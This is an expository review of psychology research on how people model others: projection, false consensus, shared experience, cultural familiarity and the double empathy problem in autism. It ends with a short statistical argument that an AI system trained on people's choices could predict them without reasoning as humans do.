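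Some of the false consensus effect may come from people interpreting the same question differently, rather than from generalising from their own response. In *Differential construal and the false consensus effect*, the effect was larger for vague questions than for specific ones, and people who chose differently also tended to interpret the options differently. Someone who imagines friends laughing along at the sign and someone who imagines strangers jeering are in effect predicting responses to different situations.

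### Do people project too much or too little?

In *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, Hoch (1987) calculated how much weight people should have given to their own attitudes when predicting other people's. Participants predicted the attitudes of the average married American consumer, the average student at their graduate school or their own spouse. Overall, 65% would have been more accurate if they had relied more on their own attitudes. The share who relied on them too much was 63% for consumers, but only 16% for fellow students and 24% for spouses.

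Even participants who overestimated how far others agreed with them could often have predicted better by projecting more. Hoch attributes this to their difficulty in identifying other useful information about the target and applying it consistently. One's own attitude may be a crude guide, but it is better than a poorly chosen alternative. Business students in Hoch's research were an exception when predicting consumers' attitudes. Dawes reports that the two groups' attitudes were negatively related, in which case any projection makes predictions worse.

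In *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, Krueger and Clement (1994) accept that some projection is reasonable and test whether people do more of it than they should. They asked 122 students whether they agreed with each of 40 statements from a personality test, and later what percentage of the general public would agree. If people give their own answers the right weight, the errors in their estimates will be unrelated to those answers. People who give their own answers too much weight will tend to overestimate support for statements they agree with and underestimate it for the others. The average correlation between error and own answer was 0.16, which indicates that students gave their own answers too much weight. The correlation did not fall when the researchers explained the bias to students beforehand or showed them the true percentage after every estimate.

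Yet the little accuracy the students had came from projection. Their estimates had an average correlation of only 0.07 with the true percentages, which fell to 0.01 when Krueger and Clement controlled for the students' own answers. Most people agree with the majority on most questions, so projection usually makes their estimates more accurate. It works badly for people with unusual views, but how much these students projected was unrelated to how typical their answers were.

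Another of Krueger and Clement's experiments casts doubt on the idea that people treat themselves as a sample of one. Students read about the Stanford experiment and imagined meeting 20 randomly chosen participants, all of whom had agreed to wear the sign. Students who would have agreed still gave estimates 15 points higher than students who would have refused. By the chip formula, changing one answer in a sample of 20 should change the estimate by only about 4.5 points. Other students answered questions about chips, and three quarters kept their estimate at 50% after imagining drawing a blue one. People seem to give their own response too much weight, even though they give an ordinary sample of one too little.

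These findings are compatible with Hoch's. Krueger and Clement asked about the general public, for whom a student's own answers were a weak guide, whereas Hoch's participants projected too little onto people who were more like them. People may project more onto those who are similar to them, but still not vary their projection enough. *Projection in person perception among spouses* found that, in 227 couples, projection increased with the similarity of the partners' shared experiences.

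### Accuracy without insight

Projection can be right without any insight, which complicates research on whether people understand similar others better. In the table above, a modeller who always copies their own response has an error four times as large for the dissimilar target as for the similar one, even though they pay no attention to either.

The psychologist Lee Cronbach warned of this problem in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (1954), an early version of his better-known 1955 article. He showed that the usual accuracy scores combined several things. Other researchers had reported correlations between accuracy, which they called empathy, and the tendency to assume similarity. Cronbach pointed out that the two scores shared some components and would overlap even if everyone answered at random.

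He divided the accuracy score into four parts. Imagine a teacher who predicts how each of her pupils will rate their own confidence in several school subjects:

- *Elevation* is whether her predictions are too high or too low overall.
- *Differential elevation* is whether she knows which pupils give themselves higher ratings in general.
- *Stereotype accuracy* is whether she knows which subjects pupils in general feel confident about.
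- *Differential accuracy* is whether she knows, for instance, that Tom is unusually confident about mathematics, given his other ratings and those of the class.

Only differential elevation and differential accuracy require her to tell the pupils apart. If her own confidence follows the same pattern as the average pupil's, she could do well on the other two by filling in the form with her own confidence ratings.

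Cronbach illustrated the method with eight applicants for jobs as interviewers, who interviewed one another and then predicted one another's answers to a questionnaire. They were good at predicting which questions would get high ratings, with an average correlation of 0.74 between predicted and actual averages, but generally poor at predicting how individuals differed. Cronbach acknowledged that eight people are too few to generalise from.

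He also showed that a modeller with weak evidence should make predictions that vary little from person to person. If her judgements correlate *r* with the truth, the spread of her predictions should be *r* times the true spread. For example, if IQs in a class have a standard deviation of 16 and a teacher's judgements correlate 0.4 with them, her estimates should have a standard deviation of 6.4. If she spreads them over the full 16, her expected squared error is 2(1 − 0.4) = 1.2 times what it would be if she guessed the average for every pupil. The same formula, 2(1 − *r*), applies to copying oneself, because in both cases the modeller treats an imperfect clue as a perfect one.

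### Separating insight from projection

Cronbach recommended scoring the components separately. A common approach today is to measure the modeller's own response as well as the target's, and estimate how much each contributes to the prediction:

prediction = *a* + *t* × (target's response) + *s* × (modeller's own response).

Here *t* measures how far predictions follow the target when the modeller's own response is held constant, and *s* measures projection. For someone who always predicts their own response, *t* is 0 and *s* is 1, even if their predictions correlate at 0.8 with a similar target's responses. To test whether similarity improves insight, researchers can compare *t* between similar and dissimilar pairs. As with any test for projection, the modeller and target must sometimes respond differently.

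Kenny and Acitelli measured accuracy and projection in their 238 couples and found both, with projection considerably stronger. The balance can vary even between two judgements about the same person. In *Accuracy and bias in perceptions of relationship authenticity* (2020), 107 couples rated themselves and their partners. Their ratings of how willing the partner was to increase intimacy showed both accuracy and projection, but their ratings of how much the partner disliked deception showed strong projection and no evidence of accuracy.

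A low *t* does not show that projecting was a mistake. If the modeller has good reason to think the target is similar, copying may be the best available method, and the resulting accuracy is real. A high *t* may also overstate the modeller's insight into the individual, because someone who knows how people usually answer will track most targets fairly well. Researchers can address this by testing whether modellers know how the target differs from the average person. *Accurate First Impressions Leave a Lasting Impression* (Human, Sandstrom and colleagues, 2012) studied this "distinctive" accuracy separately from assumed similarity and from the tendency to see others in a good light.

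Researchers can also check whether modellers respond to what a target reveals. Hodges, Johnsen and Scott (2002) had people talk with a partner about their study habits and then rate the partner's habits. People's ratings of their own habits strongly predicted their ratings of the partner's, but the number of bad habits the partner had mentioned made no significant difference.

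## Do people infer the thoughts of similar people more accurately?

People predict the opinions of those who agree with them more accurately than the opinions of those who don't, and they are often better at recognising emotions in members of their own culture. But in the main tests of shared experience, people who had been through the same thing as the person they were judging were either no more accurate than others or less accurate.

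### Predicting people who agree and people who disagree

In 2024 Payne, Bird and Catmur published two studies with 128 American participants each. According to King's College London's press release, *People are consistently and confidently wrong about those with opposing views* (2024), participants, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning, rated statements such as "Immigrants are beneficial to society" on a five-point scale. After each rating, they saw how a real but anonymous person had rated the same statement. That person counted as in-group if they agreed with the participant and out-group if they disagreed. The participant then predicted the person's answer to a different statement, for example about access to abortion.

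Each participant did this for 24 people. According to Nautilus' *We're Bad at Understanding Our Political Opponents* (2024), they were right just over half of the time about people who had agreed with them and 39% of the time about people who had not. Their average confidence was almost the same, at 74% and 72%. The confidence scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely", so a rating of 74 doesn't necessarily mean that someone expected to be right 74% of the time. But participants didn't realise how much worse they were at predicting people who disagreed with them.

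Lack of interest does not explain the difference. Participants earned money for correct predictions. Before each prediction, they could ask to see up to five more of the person's answers, but each one cost them some of that money. They asked for at least as much information about out-group members as about in-group members, but predicted their answers less accurately.

Payne suggests that people spend less time with those who disagree with them, so they have less practice at modelling them. The results fit this familiarity explanation, but they also fit the possibility that people are worse at interpreting the answers of someone they disagree with. Five answers to other political questions may also have given too little information to make up for a lack of similarity.

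### How much of the gap could projection produce?

The gap is hard to interpret because of how the researchers defined the groups. Opinions on related questions tend to go together, so someone who agrees with you about immigration is more likely than average to agree with you about abortion. People who project their own opinions onto others will therefore be right more often about the in-group.

Payne and colleagues (2025) used a similar task in their feedback experiments, and their data allow a rough estimate. They chose 56 pairs of statements from a survey of 703 Americans. The correlation between people's answers to the two statements in a pair averaged *r* = 0.34.

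To simplify, suppose people can only agree or disagree, and that both answers are equally common. Someone who agrees with the first statement in a pair then agrees with the second (1 + 0.34)/2 = 67% of the time. Now take a participant who always predicts their own opinion. If the target is a randomly chosen person who gave the same answer to the first statement, the two will also give the same answer to the second with a probability of

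0.67² + 0.33² = 56%.

If they gave different answers to the first statement, the probability is 44%. The gap is *r*², or about 12 percentage points.

But the researchers chose targets who had given the most common answers to both statements in a pair, rather than choosing them at random. In the simplified version, such a person always agrees with both statements or disagrees with both. The participant's own opinion on the second statement then matches the target's 67% of the time for the in-group and 33% for the out-group, so the gap grows to *r*, or 34 points. A participant who projected on one question in five, and did equally well with both groups on the rest, would still show a gap of about 7 points.

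In the real task, a prediction counted as correct only if it exactly matched the target's answer on a five-point scale, which lowers all the percentages and narrows the gap. If the five answers are equally common and the correlation is the same, always predicting one's own opinion produces a gap of roughly 5 to 20 points, depending on which answers the target gave. Payne and colleagues (2025) observed a gap of 6 points before any feedback (44% against 38%). Projection alone could have produced that gap, and also the gap of about 12 points in the 2024 studies if the statements in those studies were about as closely related.

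Participants may have done more than project. They were right about the out-group 38% of the time, when picking one of five answers at random would give 20%. But the targets' answers were the most common ones, so people could have beaten chance just by knowing which opinions are popular, a skill Cronbach would have called stereotype accuracy.

Participants may also have predicted their own opinion for the in-group and the opposite for the out-group. *Theory of mind on demand*, a study of how people explain their inferences about others, reports a general assumption that someone who is similar or different in one way will be so in other ways. With only two possible answers, this method of prediction works equally well for both groups. On a five-point scale, it works less well for the out-group, because the opposite of "slightly agree" might be "slightly disagree" or "strongly disagree". According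 to Payne and colleagues, people typically overestimate how extreme the other side's views are, so participants would often choose an answer that was too extreme. They could therefore score lower on the out-group even if they were equally good at judging which side each person was on.

To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to know what participants thought about the second statement in each pair, but in the 2025 experiments participants gave their opinions only on the first. The research therefore shows that people make better predictions about those who agree with them, but not that they have more insight into those people.

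### Learning about a particular person

If people misjudge the out-group because they know too little about it, correcting their mistakes should help. Payne and colleagues tried this in two ways.

In the first experiment, with 142 people, some participants learned the right answers to eight predictions they had earlier got wrong, four about in-group members and four about out-group members. The other participants saw eight of their wrong predictions again but did not learn that they were wrong. Everyone then reconsidered 16 predictions about other people. Those who got feedback were less confident but no more accurate. Eight corrections may have been too few to teach anyone much about a group, and Payne and colleagues point out that participants may have assumed that all their other predictions were right.

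In the second experiment, 90 people made 40 predictions, learned which ones were right, and could change the others. This time the researchers did not tell them the correct answers. Accuracy improved for both groups, and the in-group advantage remained.

Some improvement was inevitable, because someone who had 45% of the answers right could keep those and choose at random among the four remaining options for the rest, scoring 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.25, or 59%. Participants did significantly better than that, but they didn't necessarily need to know anything about the individual to do so. A person who learns that "strongly agree" is wrong will naturally try "slightly agree", which is usually a better bet than "strongly disagree". The researchers also left out the 13% of trials on which people had kept an answer they knew to be wrong, which inflated the final scores.

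Participants revised the same predictions, so the experiment doesn't show that they could have predicted the target's other views. Earlier research that Payne and colleagues cite is better evidence that people can learn to infer what a particular person thinks and feels. In that research, correcting people's mistakes about a target made them more accurate, but spending longer observing the target helped more.

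### Having been through the same thing

In two of the four studies in *Different faces of empathy* (Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer, 2020), participants predicted whether people who had had a similar experience would understand someone's emotions more accurately. About 77% in one study and 81% in the other thought they would, as the researchers themselves had expected.

They knew of only one earlier study that had tested this directly. In 2010 Sara Hodges and colleagues showed videotapes of 20 new mothers to 60 other women, of whom 20 had never had a child, 20 were pregnant with their first and 20 had just given birth to their first. Women whose experience was closer to the mothers' felt more concern for them, and the mothers felt better understood by these women when they saw their responses. But experience had no effect on how accurately the women inferred the mothers' thoughts and feelings.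 The viewers who were new mothers themselves tended to project their own experiences onto the women in the videos.

A comparison between two groups of 20 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a moderate advantage from giving birth. The women without children could also rely on the stereotype of a new mother, which was helpful in *Reading Between the Minds*.

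Israelashvili and colleagues tested many more people, 803 in all. Participants watched videos in which young women described a painful experience, such as a partner's cheating or a parent's illness. They rated how strongly each woman felt ten emotions, on a scale from 0 to 6, and the researchers compared these ratings with the woman's own. Participants also reported how familiar they were with the kind of experience she described. The first two studies counted experiences that had happened to someone the participant knew, while the other two asked only about first-hand experience.

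In all four studies, people who reported more similar experience tended to be *less* accurate. In the combined results, an increase of one standard deviation in reported similarity went with a drop of 0.37 standard deviations in accuracy (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.49). In the first two studies, this happened only among participants told to concentrate on the woman's feelings, not among those told to imagine themselves in her place. In the other two, it happened whatever the instructions.

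Personal distress seems to be part of the reason. In the fourth study, participants reported how they felt after each video. Those with similar experience felt more distress and more concern for the woman. Distress was associated with lower accuracy, and concern with slightly higher accuracy. The overall relationship between similarity and accuracy was −0.32, of which distress accounted for −0.19 and concern for +0.06. The remaining −0.19 was unexplained.

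The researchers acknowledge that these correlations cannot establish causes. One alternative explanation is careless answering. In the first study, the average rating was about 1.9 out of 6 both for similarity and for the women's emotions. Someone who clicked at random would average 3 on every scale, and so would appear to have had more similar experiences than most people and would also make larger errors. In the last two studies, the researchers excluded people who answered too quickly or failed both attention checks, and the relationship persisted, although such simple checks don't catch everyone who answers carelessly.

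The second study gives firmer evidence about causes because the researchers varied the order of the questions. Half of the participants first rated how they would have felt themselves, and then rated the woman's feelings. Their errors added up to 19.8 points across the ten scales, compared with 18.5 for those who rated the woman first. Thinking about their own reactions first made people a little worse at judging hers.

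*Experience similarity, mindful awareness, and accurate interpersonal understanding* reports a similar result using measures of accuracy that don't depend on whether a participant tends to give high or low ratings. 77 women aged 18 to 25 watched a video of a young woman telling an emotional story from her life. They watched it again while moving a slider to show how good or bad they thought she felt from moment to moment, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the speaker's own, second by second. Participants also retold the story, and the researchers counted how many of its 66 facts they got right.

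The women who had been through a similar experience tracked the speaker's feelings less accurately than those who had not, and remembered about three fewer facts. This evidence is weaker than that of Israelashvili and colleagues, because both differences were only moderately significant (*p* = 0.02 and *p* = 0.04) and the researchers had not registered their predictions in advance. All the participants heard the same speaker, so the result might be specific to her story.

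The missing facts suggest that some listeners were distracted, perhaps by memories of their own experience. Projection could also make listeners less accurate. Two people whose parents fell ill may have reacted very differently, perhaps because only one was close to their parent. A listener who assumes that a shared event means shared feelings will give their own reaction too much weight.

Defenders of simulation theory could reply that a shared event is a superficial similarity. Simulation depends on whether two minds respond to an event in the same way, and these studies grouped people by what had happened to them rather than by how it had affected them. That is a fair defence of the theory, but accepting it means giving up the common belief that people who have been through something are better placed to understand others going through it.

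The finding may also be limited to painful experiences. Israelashvili and colleagues used only negative stories, and they do not expect the same result for happy events, which cause little distress. All the stories in these two lines of research came from women.

### Differences in sight

A visual impairment affects far more of a person's life than a single event does. In *Social Understanding beyond the Familiar*, 29 people with a visual impairment, 14 of them totally blind, and 27 sighted people each listened to 40 very short stories. Half of the narrators were sighted and half had a visual impairment. After each story, participants chose among three statements about either what the narrator thought or a fact they could work out from the story. They chose correctly 75% of the time.

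Participants were not significantly more accurate overall when the narrator's sight matched their own. A modest advantage remains possible, since the result was close to significance (*p* = 0.08) and there were only 56 participants.

The one clear exception was that participants with a visual impairment did much worse than sighted participants, by 0.91 standard deviations, when sighted narrators told emotionally neutral stories. They had as much trouble with the facts as with the narrators' thoughts, so the problem was probably not one of mentalising. They may instead have lacked information about the situations described. The researchers point out that the neutral stories were often about particular jobs, hobbies and routines, which listeners may need to know something about, while the sad stories were more often about things that happen to everybody, such as loss and rejection.

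Sighted participants had no corresponding difficulty with narrators who had a visual impairment. But the questions about those narrators were easier (81% of answers were correct, compared with 70% for sighted narrators), which could have hidden a difference. Participants also rated how familiar each situation was to them, and these ratings had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.01 across more than 2,000 answers).

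In this study, the researchers wrote or adapted the stories, partly from the accounts of people with visual impairments, and amateur actors performed them, so "correct" meant the answer the researchers intended. The research on painful experiences avoids this weakness.

### Culture and exposure

Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady reported in 2002 that people recognise emotions more accurately in members of their own cultural group. This is probably because cultures differ modestly in how they express emotion, much as regions differ in accent.

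Familiarity with a group seems to help people read its expressions. *The influence of in-groups and out-groups on the theory-of-mind processing* describes a study in which Elfenbein and Ambady had Chinese people in China, Chinese people in the United States, Chinese Americans and Americans of non-Asian descent judge Chinese and American expressions of emotion. The more exposure participants had had to a group, the faster and more accurately they judged its expressions. Shared ancestry alone would not explain this pattern, because Chinese Americans would then read Chinese faces as well as people in China do, regardless of exposure.

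Working out what someone believes or intends is a more complex task than recognising an emotion in a face. The same article cites a study of this in Turkish children with an average age of nearly 12. The children were more accurate about Turks than about Syrians living in Turkey or northern Europeans when the questions involved mental states, but reasoned equally well about all three groups when they did not. Most tests of this kind use fictional characters, though, so there are no real thoughts to check the answers against.

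Valanides, Sheppard and Mitchell (2017), in *How accurately can other people infer your thoughts*, compared people's guesses about real thoughts with a known right answer. They asked 14 British students and 14 students from Greece and Cyprus to sit alone at a laptop and think about a time when they had felt intense pride, excitement, shame or guilt. The screen showed the name of the emotion for 30 seconds while the webcam secretly filmed the student's face. Another 16 British and 16 Mediterranean students then watched the 112 silent clips and guessed which word had been on the screen.

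The British and Mediterranean students could both tell to some extent whether a target was thinking of something good or something bad, but neither group could distinguish pride from excitement or shame from guilt. Neither group did better with targets from its own culture. The Mediterranean students were more accurate than the British students with targets of both nationalities.

The Mediterranean students lived in Britain, so familiarity could explain why they read British and Mediterranean faces equally well. It does not explain why the British students did too, since they presumably had less experience of Greeks and Cypriots than of each other. Perhaps people's expressions when they sit alone and remember something vary little between these cultures.

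Valanides and colleagues attribute the Mediterranean students' success to collectivism, meaning a concern with others and with one's ties to them. Students who scored higher on a collectivism questionnaire were more accurate, and their scores statistically accounted for the difference between the nationalities. The correlation was 0.86, which is unusually high for a questionnaire and a test of this kind, and the study had only 32 people, so the result needs to be replicated. The researchers also could not rule out that students who choose to live abroad are especially good at reading people.

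Professional experience may also help. *Empathy as a Function of Clinical Exposure* compared medical students and clinicians with people of similar age and standing outside medicine. Experienced clinicians read emotions better than their counterparts, and clinical experience was the best single predictor of accuracy. This gives some support to the idea that a nurse could learn to read patients whose condition she has never had. The support is indirect, because people who read others well may be more likely to stay in clinical work, and because the test measured recognising emotions from the eyes rather than inferring what patients were thinking.

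Familiarity therefore explains the cultural advantage in recognising emotions fairly well, and it may explain part of the gap between political in-groups and out-groups. It may also fit the research on painful experiences. People who have been through a betrayal or a parent's illness are more familiar with such events than people who have not, but they may know only their own reaction in any detail, whereas clinicians and people who live in another culture have seen how many different people react. Varied experience of other people appears to be more useful than having been through something similar oneself.

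The people in these studies differed in opinion, experience, culture or sight. Apart from the differences in sight, there is little reason to think they processed information differently, so the results provide almost no evidence on whether structural similarity helps.

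## Do autistic and non-autistic people each understand their own group better?

Autism is a developmental condition that clinicians diagnose from differences in social communication, together with repetitive behaviour and unusual responses to sensation. It is the main human example used to support the claim that similar minds understand each other better. Unlike differences in opinion or culture, it may be a structural difference between minds. If autistic and non-autistic people each understood their own group well and misread the other, structural similarity would be a plausible reason.

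The evidence only partly supports the idea that each group understands its own members better. Non-autistic people often misread autistic people, but autistic people have shown little advantage in reading each other. A large replication also did not find that mixed groups pass on information less well.

### The double empathy problem

Psychologists have long held that autistic people have social difficulties because they have a deficit in theory of mind. If so, autistic people should have trouble understanding anyone, and two autistic people should do worst together, because both have the deficit.

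Milton, an autistic sociologist, objected in *On the ontological status of autism* (2012) that understanding depends on both people. He defined the "double empathy problem" as a "disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors", which grows as their perceptions of the world diverge. It is double because both people experience it, though non-autistic people find it strange because it rarely happens to them, while autistic people experience it every day. Milton accepted that autistic people often lack insight into non-autistic people, but argued that it is equally true that non-autistic people lack insight into autistic people, and that their guesses are often "wildly inaccurate".

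Milton also points out that autistic people have to learn how non-autistic people think in order to get by, whereas most non-autistic people have no pressing reason to understand autistic people. This familiarity might make up for the lack of similarity, so that an autistic person with enough practice reads non-autistic people as well as autistic ones.

Milton's paper is an argument and contains no experiment. Livingston and colleagues (2024), in *The double empathy problem*, complain that the idea is poorly defined and does not lead to clear predictions, and that researchers confuse it with other concepts. They advise against using it in clinical practice for now. Bollen and van Grunsven (2025), in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, reply that autism research urgently needs an alternative to its mainstream approach. The complaint about confusion has some merit. Researchers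 have tested the idea by measuring how well people pass on information, how much they enjoy an interaction and how accurately they infer mental states, and only the last of these is modelling accuracy.

### Passing on a story

A diffusion chain is a controlled version of the game Telephone. Researchers tell a story to one person, who retells it to a second, who retells it to a third, and so on. The researchers count how many details survive each retelling.

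Crompton, Ropar and colleagues used this method in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (2020), with 72 adults in nine chains of eight. Three chains were autistic, three were non-autistic, and three alternated between the two. Each chain passed along a surreal story with 30 details. On average, people passed on 12.4 details in the non-autistic chains, 13.0 in the autistic chains and 8.9 in the mixed chains. Many researchers took this as strong support for Milton, since the autistic chains did as well as the non-autistic ones.

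But most of the gap was there from the first retelling. According to the lines that Crompton and colleagues fitted to their data, the first person passed on about 20 details in a non-autistic chain and 14.5 in a mixed one, and nobody later in the chain could pass on details that the first person had left out. The first person in every mixed chain was non-autistic and had heard the story from the researcher, so they had not yet had to understand anyone autistic. Crompton and colleagues suggest that these people may have felt anxious about talking to an autistic listener, or may have simplified the story for them. But there were only three of these first storytellers, and they may just have been poor at retelling stories.

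Crompton and colleagues also write that the mixed chains lost details faster, but their own coefficients show a slower loss of 1.6 details per retelling, compared with 2.2 in the non-autistic chains. The mixed chains did do worse when each person was scored against the first person in the same chain. People in the mixed chains kept 52% of the details on average, compared with 59% in the non-autistic chains and 64% in the autistic ones. The mixed chains may therefore have had problems after the first retelling too, but three chains of each type are weak evidence.

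### The replication

*Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 311 adults, 154 of them autistic, in 54 chains in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. A journal accepted the study's plan before the researchers had any results. Nearly all the chains had five or six people. Each chain passed on a fictional story and a factual passage about an obscure scientific subject, both with 30 details. This time half of the mixed chains began with an autistic person. About two thirds of participants knew whether their chain was autistic, non-autistic or mixed.

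People lost details along every type of chain, but the mixed chains did not differ significantly from the others on either task. A non-significant result can mean that there is no difference or that the study was too small to find one. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers calculated Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two statistical models:

*B* = *P*(data | type of chain makes no difference) / *P*(data | type of chain makes a difference).

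The Bayes factor, *B*, was 7.91 for the fictional story and 125 for the factual passage, so both sets of data favour no difference. Multiplying the odds someone gave to no difference beforehand by *B* gives the odds they should hold after seeing the data. Someone who first thought the two possibilities equally likely should end up 89% confident that there is no difference for fiction, and 99% for facts. Someone persuaded by the 2020 results might have thought a difference four times as likely as none. Their odds in favour of no difference should become 7.91/4, or about 2 to 1, for fiction and about 31 to 1 for facts.

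A Bayes factor near 1 means that the data favour neither model. The factor for whether telling people about their chain affected their recall of the fictional story was 0.85, so the study did not settle that question. The value also depends on the size of the difference assumed in the second model. The researchers used their software's default settings, and a difference much smaller than the assumed size could still exist.

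On the fictional story, the autistic chains lost about three more details than the non-autistic chains between the first person and the sixth. Nobody had predicted this difference, which was only just significant (*p* = 0.042) and did not appear for the factual passage, so it may well be due to chance.

Crompton and colleagues think the most likely reason for the different results is that their new participants varied more in age, gender, ethnicity and IQ. Two people who differ in whether they are autistic may match in other ways that matter more. They also suggest that the autistic participants, who were younger than those in 2020, may have done more "masking" (hiding autistic traits to fit in). Retelling a story is also mostly one-way, so problems that arise in ordinary conversation may not show up. These explanations are all possible, but a simpler one is that the 2020 result, which came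 from only nine chains, was due to chance.

Wilks, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, used a task that relied less on language. The first person watched a video of someone folding a Rubik's Twist, a puzzle toy made of 24 wedges, into the shape of a dog, and then showed the next person how to do it. Again the types of chain did not differ significantly, and the mixed chains scored slightly higher than the non-autistic ones. The 310 participants seem to be nearly the same people as in the replication, so this result is not an independent confirmation. Participants could also improve on the shape they had been shown by trial and error, so their scores may not reflect only how well information was passed on.

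These experiments show that autistic adults can pass information to each other about as well as non-autistic adults can, which is hard to reconcile with a general deficit in communication. They provide little evidence that mixing the groups does harm. They also provide little evidence about mentalising, because the researchers deliberately chose material with no social content, and a listener could retell the bear's adventures without knowing what the storyteller was thinking.

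### Enjoying the interaction

In the replication, participants rated rapport, the feeling that an interaction is going well, on five sliders for how enjoyable, easy, successful, friendly and awkward the interaction was, giving a total out of 500. Storytellers' ratings were 36 points higher in non-autistic chains than in mixed ones, and listeners' ratings were 22 points higher.

Autistic chains showed no such advantage. Their ratings were only two or three points above those of the mixed chains, for both tellers and listeners. Crompton and colleagues write in their discussion that people preferred learning from someone of their own group, but their figures support this only for non-autistic people.

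Earlier results supported Milton's view more. *Neurotype-Matching, but Not Being Autistic, Influences Self and Observer Ratings* (Crompton, Sharp and colleagues, 2020) reports rapport ratings from 72 people, apparently the same ones who had passed on the bear story. Rapport was highest in non-autistic pairs, lower in autistic pairs and lowest in mixed pairs. Another 78 people, who watched videos of some of the pairs without knowing who was autistic, also rated mixed pairs lowest, but they rated autistic pairs highest.

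In *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem* (Jones, Botha and colleagues, 2023), 102 non-autistic students watched strangers getting to know each other. The students rated conversations between two non-autistic people as smoother than mixed ones (5.1 against 4.6 on an eight-point scale) and enjoyed watching them more. Conversations between two autistic people fell in between and did not differ significantly from either.

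The evidence is therefore fairly strong that non-autistic people get on better with each other than with autistic people, but it is less certain that autistic people get on better with each other. In the replication, people who knew what kind of chain they were in gave ratings 18 to 20 points higher than people who did not, although the difference was just short of significance for tellers. So part of the awkwardness may come from not knowing why someone is behaving unusually. As with the new mothers in the previous section, good rapport is not evidence of accurate mentalising.

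### Reading movements and feelings

The most direct tests of mentalising use animated triangles. People often see two moving triangles as teasing or surprising each other, and autistic people have tended to describe such animations less appropriately than non-autistic people do. But non-autistic experimenters had usually made the animations. In 2016 Edey and colleagues asked autistic and non-autistic people to make their own animations and to interpret those made by both groups. Non-autistic people interpreted animations by non-autistic people better than those by autistic people, while autistic people did equally well with both.

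Edey and colleagues thought movement might be the reason. The autistic participants' animations were jerkier, meaning that the triangles changed speed more abruptly. According to one version of simulation theory, people interpret a movement by comparing it with how they would have moved themselves, so someone who moves differently would be harder to read.

Schuster, Fraser and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematics and observer-animator kinematic similarity predict mental state attribution*, tested this explanation with 37 members of the public. The participants made animations on a touchscreen and rated other people's. They rated an animation more accurately when its jerkiness was closer to that of their own animation of the same word. The effect on reading mental states was small and came mainly from animations of mocking.

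*A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults* (Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) repeated Edey's experiment with 97 adults in Britain and Japan. After each animation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to depict each of six words. Their score was the rating for the right word minus the average rating for the other five. The table shows how many more points each group scored on mental-state animations made by its own members than on those made by the other group in the same country.

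| Observers | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic | +7.1 | −0.2 |
| Autistic | −4.1 | −3.2 |

If similarity helped both groups, all four numbers would be positive. Only the 7.1 is, and it is uncertain, with a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to 15.6. This difference became clearer when the researchers added animations of actions such as following and dancing, so the difficulty was not specific to mental states. Averaged over the two British groups, the advantage of sharing a group with the animator was (7.1 − 4.1)/2, or 1.5 points out of 100.

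Schuster and colleagues regard the British result as support for a two-way mismatch. It shows that non-autistic people can struggle to read autistic people, but the autistic observers found the autistic participants' animations no easier, so these animations may have been less clear to everyone. British autistic people also did 8 points better with animations by Japanese autistic people than with those by British autistic people, which neither similarity nor familiarity would predict.

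The evidence on movement gives similarity more support. British observers, autistic or not, were 2 points less accurate for each standard deviation increase in the difference between their own jerkiness and the animation's. In Japan, this difference did not affect accuracy. Crompton and colleagues also cite research in which autistic and non-autistic observers were each better at predicting the actions of people in their own group. Moving similarly may therefore help people read each other's movements, at least in some cultures.

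A shared diagnosis does not guarantee this likeness. In the 2025 experiment, autistic people's animations were no jerkier than other people's on average, but in Britain they varied more from person to person. Two autistic people may differ from each other in how they move, and perhaps in how they think, as much as either differs from a non-autistic person. Comparing diagnostic groups is therefore a weak test of structural similarity, so the lack of an own-group advantage among autistic people does not refute simulation theory.

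### Following someone's emotions

A task with triangles is far from ordinary life, and its "right answer" is the word the animator was asked to depict, not something the animator felt. *Do you feel me?* (Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues, 2024) used real emotions instead. The researchers filmed two autistic and two non-autistic people describing events that had made them happy, sad, angry or afraid, or had left them unmoved. Then 81 members of the public watched the films and continuously rated how strongly the speaker was feeling the emotion. The researchers correlated these ratings with the speaker's own.

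Viewers followed the autistic speakers less closely than the non-autistic speakers when the speakers were happy (an average correlation of 0.78, against 0.87) or sad (0.86 against 0.91). The groups did not differ significantly for anger, fear or the neutral stories, and viewers were equally good at naming both groups' emotions. There were only two speakers in each group, so the differences may reflect those four individuals rather than autism.

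Cheang and colleagues also expected viewers with more autistic traits to have an advantage with the autistic speakers, but found none. Even the group with the most traits, however, scored below the average for autistic people. The researchers did not set out to test autistic viewers and did not ask whether any viewers had a diagnosis, so their experiment covers only one side of the double empathy problem. An earlier study that they describe covered both sides, using photographs of facial expressions. Non-autistic people recognised expressions less well when the person photographed was autistic, and autistic people were just as poor at recognising autistic people's expressions.

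Unequal practice could roughly explain why non-autistic people have difficulty understanding autistic people but autistic people have no matching advantage in understanding each other. Autistic people grow up surrounded by non-autistic people, while many non-autistic people have known few autistic people well. On the Mind-space account, both groups would then base their maps of other minds mostly on non-autistic people. Researchers could test this explanation by studying non-autistic people who have lived or worked with many autistic people, much as the nurse had cared for patients with schizophrenia.

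## Can an AI system predict people without reasoning as they do?

Practice with many different people seems to help human modellers more than resembling the people they model. If so, a machine could learn to predict people from records of their behaviour, even if it works nothing like a human brain.

Some simple statistics supports this argument. Suppose people in situation *s* choose option *y* with probability *p*(*y* | *s*), and an AI system gives that option probability *q*(*y* | *s*). Developers usually train such a system by adjusting it to make the average of −log *q* over people's actual choices as low as possible. With enough choices from situation *s*, this average is

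−Σ *p* log *p* + Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*),

where each sum runs over the options. The first part measures how unpredictable people are, and no modeller can reduce it. The second part is zero if *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. Any system whose probabilities match the frequencies of people's choices therefore gets the best possible score, however it arrives at them.

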